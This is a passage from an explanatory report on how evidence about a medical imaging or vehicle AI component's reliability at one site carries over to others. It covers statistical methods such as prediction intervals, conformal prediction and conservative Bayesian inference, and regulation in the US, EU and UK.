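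If one of the tested sites is unacceptable, 95% confidence that at least 95% of sites are acceptable requires testing 93 sites instead of 59. A closed network needs fewer tested sites. In a screening programme with exactly 100 centres, if 39 randomly chosen centres are all acceptable, that is enough to claim with 95% confidence that at least 95 of the 100 are.

Each site's verdict also rests on a limited number of cases. If the test at each site wrongly passes an unacceptable site up to 5% of the time, 59 passes out of 59 still support the claim that at least 94.7% of sites are acceptable. So if every site can supply enough labelled cases, the number of sites is usually a bigger obstacle than the accuracy of each verdict.

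Dividing the same sites in more ways does not add sites to a study. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tests models that predict patient deaths, dividing hospitals and care units between training, calibration and testing in 28 ways. With three types of model, this produced 84 fitted models, but the researchers caution that the 28 divisions share sites and so are not independent replications.

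### Prediction intervals

Counting reduces each site to a pass or a fail, and loses the information about how well it did. A random-effects meta-analysis uses the measured performance itself. It assumes that the true performance at different sites follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that each measured result is the true value plus sampling error. The confidence interval for μ then supports an average claim, and a second, wider range supports a next-site claim. This is the prediction interval, which Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed for such analyses in 2009:

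estimated mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated mean, and t is about 2, or more if there are few sites. Testing more sites shrinks SE towards zero, but τ remains because sites really differ. In the 20-hospital study, the mean miss rate lies between about 8% and 12%, but the prediction interval for another hospital runs from about 1% to 19%.

Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, tested QRISK2, a formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on records from 364 general practices. They used a version of the AUC for outcomes that take years to appear. The average across practices was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88. An earlier validation on the same data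 had ignored the differences between practices.

A good average can hide much larger differences. Riley and colleagues also describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Across 12 studies with 10,014 patients, the model predicted an average of 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, which is almost perfect. The prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict little more than a third of the true number of cases, or nearly three times the true number.

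Some published prediction intervals cover several models. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* reports an average AUC of 0.83 in external validation, with a prediction interval from 0.64 to 0.97. Because the analysis combined different models, the interval reflects differences between models as well as between places.

A 95% prediction interval contains 95% of true values only on average over many meta-analyses, as Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals contained nearly all of the true values, so some of the others must have contained far fewer than 95%. Someone reading a single published interval can't tell which kind it is.

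Even the average coverage can fall short of 95%. In the simulations of *Random effects meta‐analysis*, the usual interval contained the new value 87% of the time with ten studies and modest real differences between them. With small differences, coverage was 91% even with 100 studies. It was close to 95% only when there were at least five studies and the real differences were fairly large compared with sampling error.

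The bell-curve assumption is another weakness. Mátrai and colleagues note that critics often question it, because it is easy to justify only if the variation between studies is the sum of many independent factors. A software version that makes a model's scores jump is a single large factor. A bell curve fitted to Mia's false-alarm rates at the other UK sites would have made the Grampian figure look practically impossible.

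### Guarantees for a new environment

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set the width of a model's prediction ranges, without assuming a normal distribution. In its basic form, it requires the labelled cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) describes how brain scans pooled from many centres systematically violate this condition, because magnet strengths, manufacturers' scan settings and patients differ between centres.

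Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use a weaker condition that fits the two-level model. The sites must be exchangeable with each other, and so must the cases within each site. Their method scores each labelled case by how far the model's answer was from the truth. With K sites, each site gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its cases. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new site, whose errors the method treats as infinitely large. The method then returns a set of answers large enough to cover 95% of the total weight. With fewer than 19 sites, the new site's weight exceeds 5%, so the set has to include every possible answer.

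Dunn and colleagues' method of drawing one case per site needs at least 39 sites to give a useful 95% interval with both an upper and a lower limit. Another of their methods, which builds an interval for each site and then combines them, needs 79 sites with 79 cases each. Averaging the sites' distributions works with any number of sites, but its 95% coverage is guaranteed only as the number of sites approaches infinity.

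All of these guarantees support an average claim, in the sense used above, because they apply to one new case at a new site, averaged over the sites that might have been chosen. They would still hold if the answers were always wrong at one site in 20 and always right at the others.

In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) aim for a claim about the next site, for example that with 90% probability at least 95% of the answers there will be right. One version of their method trains the model on some of the sites and finds, for each of the other sites, how wide the answers must be to cover 95% of its cases. It then chooses a width that is enough for at least 90% of those other sites.

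They tried this on measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, from 15 laboratory electrodes, treating each as a separate environment. They built the intervals from five electrodes, with roughly 20,000 measurements each, and tested them on the other ten. When they required a guarantee for much more than two-thirds of new electrodes, the method always returned the whole possible range of concentrations, from 0 to 2,000, because five electrodes were too few, even with about 100,000 measurements in total.

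Duchi and colleagues also classified animals in photographs from 219 wildlife cameras, using 50 of the cameras to build the method. They found that when the guarantee has to cover nearly all new sites, unusual environments tend to determine how wide the answers are for every site. To correct for this, they use a few labelled cases from the new site to estimate how difficult it is, and scale the answers accordingly. This made the answers noticeably narrower in their experiments.

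*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a site that has too few cases of its own for a useful guarantee. Half of the local cases are used to adapt the model's predictions to the site, and the other half are combined with cases from other sites to set the width. The method also depends on how many cases the new site will eventually have, which isn't known in advance, so it uses the number from another site chosen at random. The guarantee still holds for the average new case. The researchers tested the method on simulations and American income data, not on images.

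The proof also requires the number of cases at a site to be unrelated to what those cases are like. This may well not hold for hospitals, since a large specialist centre sees different patients from a small local hospital.

### Who chooses the sites?

Counting sites, prediction intervals and the hierarchical guarantees all assume that the new site comes from the same distribution as the sites in the study. A random draw from a list of all hospitals would ensure this, but hospitals usually join a study because the vendor approached them and they agreed. Such hospitals may have newer machines, better archives and staff with time to label images, any of which could be associated with better performance. In Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian tumour study, every model did better at specialist cancer centres (AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than at other centres (0.85 to 0.93).

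Suppose a detector is unacceptable at the 30% of hospitals that have old X-ray machines, and these hospitals are one-fifth as likely as others to join the vendor's study. If ten hospitals were chosen at random, the chance that all ten would look acceptable would be 2.8%. If the vendor recruited them, the chance would be 44%. Either study could report ten out of ten, and a reader couldn't tell from the results how the hospitals had been chosen.

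The best evidence that this happens comes from an energy conservation programme in the United States. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomised trials of the programme, covering 8.6 million households. Although each trial was sound and the first ten supplied rich data on individual households, predictions from those ten substantially overstated the savings at the next 101 sites. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with households that used a lot of energy, so the effect fell as they extended the programme to others. An imaging company that starts with enthusiastic university hospitals could see the same pattern.

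Results from one kind of site can also be wrong for another kind. Riley and colleagues describe the Wells score, which doctors use to rule out deep vein thrombosis. Among the hospital outpatients on whom researchers developed it, 3% of those rated low risk had a clot, compared with 12% in general practice. Adding more outpatient departments to the original study would have narrowed the prediction interval without bringing it closer to the result in general practice.

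For trials run at many sites, *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) discusses dividing all eligible sites into groups by characteristics that affect the result, drawing sites at random from each group, and replacing any site that declines with another from the same group. For an imaging tool, the groups could be defined by the make and age of the machines. This reduces the bias from refusals but cannot remove it if the hospitals that refuse differ in some unrecorded way from otherwise similar ones that agree.

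*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) suggests choosing sites to guard against a named threat, such as a shift towards poorer places. This protects against the worst case in that direction, but only if somebody has thought of the threat beforehand, and nobody at Grampian had listed a software upgrade as one.

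## Can evidence from one site count towards another?

A manufacturer that cannot treat its sites as a random sample could test at each one. For a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, each site needs about 3,000 failure-free cases, so twenty hospitals need 60,000, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each case. The component must also be much better than the bound to have a fair chance of passing. One with a true pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so at all twenty hospitals.

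The opposite policy is to test at one hospital and count the 3,000 cases everywhere. This requires no further testing, but it is right only if the component fails no more often at the other nineteen hospitals. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a 2026 paper on automated vehicles, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao write that existing practice often either reuses old evidence in full or discards it. Neither is satisfactory if an assessor has good but uncertain reasons to think that the new place is no worse than the old one. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to give the old evidence partial credit.

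### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor describes beliefs about an unknown pfd with a probability distribution, the prior, and uses test results to update it to a new distribution, the posterior. "95% confidence" in a bound here means that the assessor gives the bound a 95% probability of being true. In the tests described so far, it meant that a component worse than the bound would pass at most 5% of the time.

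The prior is hard to choose because it must assign a probability to every possible value of the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people who pick a mathematically convenient prior add assumptions they cannot justify. When the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions.

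With CBI, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method updates all of them with the test results and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

Suppose the assessor wants to claim a pfd of at most 0.001. The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at 0.0001, the highest value the belief allows, because clean tests favour it least there. It puts the other 20% just above 0.001, where the claim is false but the component survives testing as easily as possible. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

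0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

| Failure-free tests | Lowest confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 200 | 82.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% |
| 1,730 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 98.3% |

The prior belief reduces the testing needed for 95% confidence from about 3,000 cases to 1,730, but a weak belief increases it. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that an automated vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than those drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident.

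In the 80% example, no number of failure-free tests supports a bound below 0.0001, because the assessor never expressed a belief in anything better.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior also depends on the claim, the statistical model and the observations. Before any testing, the prior in the example gives an average pfd of 0.00028, but another prior that fits the same 80% belief gives 0.2, because it puts the remaining 20% probability on the component always failing.

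### One vehicle in winter and summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply CBI to a vehicle that has driven in one city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer with the same software. They count failures per scenario, a short episode of traffic, rather than per camera frame.

Vehicle makers usually describe where a car may drive by its operational design domain (ODD), a set of conditions such as road types and weather. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call an ODD an operational profile without its distribution. Two seasons can share an ODD and still differ in how often it rains. The 2026 method therefore describes each season by a target operational domain (TOD), modelled as a probability distribution over scenarios. The vehicle has one pfd in the winter domain and another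 in the summer domain, and the assessor holds three beliefs about them:

- The winter pfd is at most 0.0001, with 80% confidence.
- The summer pfd is at most 0.0001, with 80% confidence.
- The summer pfd is no higher than the winter pfd, with 90% confidence.

The claim is again a pfd of at most 0.001, this time in summer. Each prior is now a distribution over pairs of pfds, one for each season, and the failure-free scenarios from both seasons update it together. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises their confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. The gain levels off as the winter evidence grows.

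Those two percentages are too high for a worst case. Without winter evidence the problem reduces to the single-site one above, where 200 clean tests give 82.7%. For the other figure, one prior that fits all three beliefs is enough to show the error:

| Probability | Winter pfd | Summer pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | just above 0.001 | the same as in winter |
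| 10% | 0 | just above 0.001 |

After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, this prior gives a confidence of 84.7%, so 89.9% is not the lowest value. The correction changes the rate of exchange between winter and summer scenarios fairly little. Under the stated beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios count for about 160 summer ones, reducing the summer testing needed for 95% confidence from 1,730 scenarios to about 1,570. Most of the saving compared with 3,000 therefore comes from the 80% belief about summer itself, and little comes from the winter driving.

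Winter driving counts for so little because of the possibility in the last row of the table, a vehicle that is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer. Clean winter driving makes this possibility more likely compared with the others. Under these beliefs, the benefit of winter driving peaks at about 260 summer scenarios, after about 2,200 winter scenarios, and then shrinks. Beyond about 5,600 winter scenarios, the assessor would have higher confidence if they ignored the winter evidence. The paper's example stops at 1,000 winter scenarios, before the decline begins.

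The same calculation with other degrees of confidence in "no worse" gives very different results:

| Confidence that summer is no worse | Summer scenarios that 1,000 winter ones replace |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 |
| 99% | about 890 |
| 95% | about 530 |
| 90% | about 160 |
| 80% | none |

Zhao and colleagues' study of road testing shows a similar pattern for a vehicle that moves from city A to city B. It has driven 69 million miles in A without a death, just enough to support the claim about human drivers there. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, the vehicle needs no further miles in B. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the vehicle needed in A, because the assessor held a strong belief about its safety in A but had only the comparison between the cities for B. Here too, a very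 long clean record in A, which Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true", eventually increases the testing needed in B.

### Who can say that a new site is no worse?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their 90% belief on exposure to adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility in heavy traffic. These make up 14% of the winter domain and 9% of the summer one. The difference supports the belief, but they do not calculate the 90% from these figures, and they leave a method for doing so to future work.

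The shares also describe only the mix of scenarios. If failures happened only in adverse scenarios, those in summer would need to cause failures just 1.6 times as often as those in winter to cancel summer's advantage. Low sun or more cyclists could conceivably do that. Still, it is reasonable to believe that the same vehicle will do no worse on the same streets in better weather. Waymo's crash rates, roughly similar in five American cities, might support the same belief about a similar city.

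If the new site is a hospital with an older scanner, or a city with denser traffic than the first, the sensible belief is that it is worse, and the method then gives little or no credit for the old evidence. An assessor could claim a limit on how much worse it is. If the probability of failure on demand (pfd) at the new site is certainly at most ten times the pfd at the old one, 30,000 clean cases at the old site support a bound of 1 in 1,000 at the new one. Somebody would have to justify the factor of ten, and the fracture detector's results at the wrist suggest that this would be difficult, since nobody predicted which hospital would do worse.

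It therefore helps to test first at the site that looks hardest, because "no worse" then holds for as many other sites as possible. This works if sites can be ranked, but hospitals often can't be, as when one has sicker patients and another has older machines. The belief that a site is no worse can also seem safe and be wrong. Few people would have expected a routine software upgrade on Grampian's mammography machines to triple Mia's recall rate.

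*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a famous failure of this kind. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which tracks a rocket's motion, in Ariane 5. They wrongly believed that Ariane 5 would be no more demanding for the platform, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996. The platform's good record on Ariane 4 was real evidence about a different operational profile.

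Littlewood and colleagues mainly study what happens when a supposedly better system replaces an old one in the same environment, but they note that the mathematics is the same for one system in two environments. French railway law, for instance, requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. They knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the belief that a system meets such a requirement, although they thought it might be feasible. They suggest using evidence such as the track record of similar changes and the reliability of the tools used to check them. For a scanner, that track record would be how often past upgrades had harmed the component.

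### Certainty does not make the old distribution safe to reuse

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to take the old site's pfd distribution after all its testing, use it as the prior for the new site, and update it with new tests. This holds even if the assessor is certain that the new site is no worse than the old one.

Suppose the old distribution leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is 1 in 100. A component that bad would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so passing them all at the new site practically rules it out. But a component that is no worse than 1 in 100 could have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and it would then pass 1,000 tests 37% of the time. The assessor's 1% doubt could therefore survive the tests as doubt about this smaller pfd. Reusing the old distribution instead assigns the doubt to pfds so high that testing quickly removes it.

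The error grows with the number of tests. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's average pfd is about 1 in 1,000. The first column of results below shows an ordinary Bayesian update of the old system's pfd distribution, and the second shows their worst case for an assessor who is certain that the new system's pfd is no higher.

| Clean tests in the new situation | Old distribution reused: failures per million | Worst case: failures per million |
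|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

The shortcut and the worst case agree before testing, which is why the shortcut looks conservative. After 100,000 clean tests, the shortcut understates the worst case almost threefold. This is consistent with the rule that old miles count in full if the new site is certain to be no worse, because that rule starts from a single belief, such as "90% confident in this bound". The worst prior allowed by that belief already puts all the doubt at the smallest value that violates the claim.

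If the assessor in the same example is 90% confident, instead of certain, that the new situation is no worse, no number of clean tests there brings the worst-case average below 86 failures per million. Clean tests can never remove a small suspicion that the new situation is worse if the assessor has no other beliefs about it.

### Letting early use earn wider use

A new site can also build up its own evidence through limited use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes this for aircraft. Certifiers cannot get enough evidence to predict failure-free flight over the whole life of an aircraft type, but they only need enough for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those months are free of failures, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

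Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such a fleet may grow. They start from the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and use CBI to find the lowest chance of getting through a given amount of future use without a mishap. This chance depends on how long the future period is relative to the past one. If the prior probability of no fault is 90%, a clean record supports about 94% confidence in a mishap-free period five times as long. That figure assumes the worst case, in which a faulty system had about a 70% chance of surviving so far and has a 17% chance of surviving the longer period. A much more dangerous system would probably have failed already.

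Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the future period that the evidence covers at the required confidence. They measure it in amount of use rather than calendar time, so it runs out sooner as use expands. Suppose one hospital has used a system to read 1,000 X-rays a month for six months without a dangerous failure, and the horizon is five times the number read so far, or 30,000 X-rays. That would last the hospital 30 months, but if ten more hospitals of the same size joined, it would last less than three. With the same fivefold horizon, a year without a dangerous failure covers about the next five years for a vehicle fleet of constant size, but only about the next year and a half for one that grows by a constant number of vehicles a month.

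A vendor can keep the horizon longer by expanding more slowly. In one example, five vehicles run for two years and the factory then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year instead keeps it at 15.4 months or more.

All of this assumes that the system's use stays the same. The ten new hospitals could rely on the first one's record only if their profiles matched or an assessor could defend the claim of "no worse". Staged deployment is therefore much more convincing within one site, where the limited early use can sample the site's own profile. The sample has to be fair, because starting a detector with weekday outpatients gives no evidence about bedside X-rays at night. The hospital could instead run the detector on all its X-rays without showing anyone the results, so that the evidence covers the full case mix and no patient's care depends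 on the detector.

Another problem is the prior probability of no fault, which might suit a simple safety system, but no one would give a fracture detector a 90% chance of never missing a fracture. For imaging, the method could at most cover a rare and severe kind of failure. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence in perfection for cars that drive anywhere either, so they use a small bound on the accident rate as an approximation for the first months. With 80% confidence in that bound and a required 90% chance of no mishap, a period without mishaps supports three times as much future use. One test vehicle in the first month can therefore become three in the second and nine in the third.

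The lecture abstract *SCSC Talk* (2022) argues that relying on mishap-free testing alone, even with the assumption of a "probably perfect" system, exposes other road users to undue risk. It extends the criticism to phased releases of software updates, and proposes building up the whole safety case in stages instead of relying on exposure. By Bishop and colleagues' figures, 95% confidence over a horizon 100 times as long as the past record requires a prior probability of nearly 95%, so the clean record adds almost nothing. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept field data as a way to improve confidence over time, but only after other evidence gives a reasonable expectation of safety. They also consider a robust safety culture essential. A hospital in an early stage still puts its patients at risk, and the mathematics limits that risk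 only if the prior belief is sound.

### When the records leave out details

Staged deployment relies on records from ordinary use, which are often less detailed than test results. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by a false alarm or a miss, and the records may show that it failed but not which type of failure occurred.

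The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after a single one. Salako and Muhammad ask how many further failure-free decisions would restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. For very long records, an assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about a thousand times as many as one who only counts "one failure".

This is because a monitor can be good overall and almost never make one kind of error. If that kind is a miss, a miss is much less likely if the monitor is good than if it is bad, and a plain count of errors does not show this. Without evidence that even good monitors make each kind of error at some minimum rate, no amount of failure-free operation restores the assessor's confidence. When the records do not say which kinds of error occurred, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible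 combination and using the lowest. A hospital log that notes only "AI result corrected" would require the same calculation.

They also examine the assumption that failures on successive demands are independent. If there is some doubt about this assumption, the lowest confidence rises at first as failure-free demands accumulate, then falls, because a very long failure-free run may only mean that easy conditions have persisted. The X-rays from one quiet month at one hospital could form such a run.

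Salako and Muhammad restrict their bounds to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. Anyone reusing a record therefore has to know when those changes happened. In Grampian, a log of only dates and results would have shown the jump in Mia's recall rate but not its cause.

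## How do medical device and vehicle rules deal with differences between sites?

Evidence from one site should count at another only if someone has compared the two, and whether anyone must make that comparison depends on the law. Regulators differ in the distribution against which they approve a product, who checks it at a new site, and what triggers a new check. Most rules for medical devices and cars apply to changes in the product (F in the pfd formula) rather than changes in where it is used (P).

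### Clearance in the United States

Most AI imaging tools reach American hospitals through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA clears the device for an intended use, such as marking suspected fractures on adults' X-rays, at any hospital in the country. The operational profile behind the clearance is the manufacturer's test set, which pools images in proportions that depend on which hospitals supplied them.

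In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommended that manufacturers test on data from several sites, independent of the training data, and report results separately for different groups of patients. It also discussed plans for monitoring a device's performance in use. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

Public records suggest that many devices reached the market with little evidence from more than one place. In their 2021 article *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices approved from 2015 to 2020. For 93 devices, the summary did not report testing at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, and 12 of those devices had one or two. Even a manufacturer that tested two randomly chosen hospitals and found both acceptable could claim with 95% confidence only that at least 22%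 of hospitals are acceptable. The count is old, and a public summary may omit tests that the FDA saw, but a hospital choosing a product has to rely on what is public.

The FDA does not check the device again when another hospital buys it. It regulates manufacturers, and hospitals decide how to use the product. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but these reports will not reveal a higher miss rate unless someone connects the missed fractures to the software.

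A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a learned component may need frequent updates, the FDA lets manufacturers describe future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the FDA's final guidance on these plans to 18 August 2025, after a version of December 2024. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a plan describes the changes, gives a protocol for developing and validating them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the changes without another submission if it follows the plan exactly.

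These plans can cover differences between hospitals. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the manufacturer should specify whether each change is global, meaning the same for every customer, or local. A local change can adapt the device to one site or one patient, within its intended use. A plan could also let a device accept new types of input.

Suppose a mammography tool has a plan that lets the manufacturer reset the decision threshold at each hospital without a new submission. The manufacturer must use at least 100 local cancers to reset it, and sensitivity and specificity must both reach 85% on separate local cases. If either falls short, the manufacturer cannot make the change under the plan.

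Such a plan would have allowed new thresholds after a software upgrade like the one in Grampian, but it would not necessarily have alerted anyone to the problem. Only the X-ray machines had changed, so the tool's manufacturer had nothing to submit. Unless the tool's labelling excludes the new software or the manufacturer monitors for such upgrades, the hospital has to notice the problem itself.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

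In the European Union, all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. The manufacturer can then put a CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state. A hospital in Portugal can buy a tool that a German body certified, and no Portuguese authority repeats the assessment.

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the data sets behind a high-risk AI system to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. This comes close to an operational profile, but the requirement applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", which the manufacturer writes. For a tool intended for adults in European hospitals, the setting might be a whole continent. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that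 reflect its setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4), but the Act does not specify how many sites the data must come from.

Hospitals will also have duties under Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and, where they control the input data, to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital controls its own X-ray machines, so it could arguably have to check that the images still suit the AI tool after a machine's software is updated. Of the provisions discussed here, this one comes closest to making a change at a site trigger a legal duty.

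None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first. Those standards may settle how narrowly manufacturers have to define a setting.

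Great Britain accepts medical devices with the European CE mark as well as those with its own mark. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has a safety standard, DCB0160, for organisations that deploy health software. It requires a hospital trust to name a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case for its own use of the product, but it sets no minimum number of local test cases.

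The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, has also used a conditional form of approval. In January 2025 it said urgent care departments could use four fracture-detection tools while the NHS collected more evidence. One was RBfracture, which missed more wrist and hand fractures at one European hospital than at two others.

### Should every hospital test the tool itself?

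In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues proposed that each hospital test a tool on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test at intervals for as long as the tool remained in use. They took the idea from companies that run machine learning products, where engineers routinely monitor models after release. The first test would catch differences between the hospital and the training data, and the later ones would catch changes at the hospital.

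Van Calster and colleagues also argue that validation is never finished, but they want more external evidence, because results from many places show how much a model's performance varies. The two proposals can work together. A hospital that has not yet bought a tool needs results from elsewhere to choose between products, and rare kinds of case may never appear in its own test. Local tests become more useful once the hospital has a candidate and can run it on its own images. It is therefore too strong to say that local tests should replace external validation, although only local tests sample the hospital's own profile.

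Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand also advised departments in a 2024 joint statement to evaluate AI tools locally and monitor them afterwards. In the same year the American College of Radiology began a voluntary scheme to recognise centres that keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them on local data and track their performance.

Small hospitals may not have enough cases or staff for this. If a tool misses 20 of 100 local fractures, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. If one X-ray in five shows a fracture, a radiologist has to review 500 X-rays to find those 100. Rarer diseases take far longer, and the work starts again after each change to the tool or the machines.

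Many hospitals already skip such tests. Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in January 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a national survey used predictive models, and that 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on local data. Wealthier hospitals were more likely to have checked. The survey mostly covered models that use patient records. The share of hospitals that check imaging tools may well be lower, because those tests also need someone to read the images.

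Small hospitals that have the same model of X-ray machine with the same software version could pool their cases and use a common threshold. Each would also need some local cases to check that its failure rates within each class are similar to the others'. A hospital with too few cases for this check can still monitor how often the tool flags a patient.

Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations, and changing a decision threshold might count as a substantial modification. A hospital that finds a tool miscalibrated should therefore go back to the manufacturer rather than adjust it itself. The American plans for local changes are valuable here because they let a manufacturer respond to one hospital's results without seeking approval again.

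### When past driving counts as evidence

Under IEC 61508, engineers can use an element's operating history as evidence for a new use, and call the element "proven in use", if its function is clearly specified, the records concern a specific configuration, and the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If the conditions differ, they must analyse the differences and test where necessary.

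The standard defines conditions broadly, as all the factors that could trigger a hidden fault, including the environment, how people use the element and the other systems connected to it. Under such a rule, an engineer would have to examine the effect of new software on a connected X-ray machine. But "sufficiently close" is looser than the identical distributions that Ladkin and Littlewood require, and the assessor has to judge what qualifies.

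ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, requires that for functions with the highest safety rating, a manufacturer show with 70% confidence that dangerous incidents occur less than once in a billion hours. With no incidents, this takes ln(1/0.3) = 1.2 billion hours of use. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would need three years, during which the component could not change materially. A manufacturer that updates its detector every few months would never accumulate enough hours.

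ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, as Salako and Muhammad note, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings. Engineers using it classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to reduce the unknown hazardous ones. A new country can add scenarios nobody had listed, such as a moose on an icy road. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components, and UL 4600, an American standard, provides a structure for checking the evidence in a safety case. Companies can use ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 to examine a move to a new city, but none of these standards establishes an authority to decide whether the company may operate there.

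### A Dutch approval offered to the rest of Europe

In 2026 European governments had to decide whether one country's approval of a learned driving system should count in the others. The system was Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026.

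RDW used Article 39 of the EU vehicle approval regulation, an exemption for technology that EU rules do not yet cover, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that the applicant must show at least the same level of safety as existing rules provide. Other member states can then recognise the approval one by one, and a committee of all 27 member states votes on whether it should apply across the EU.

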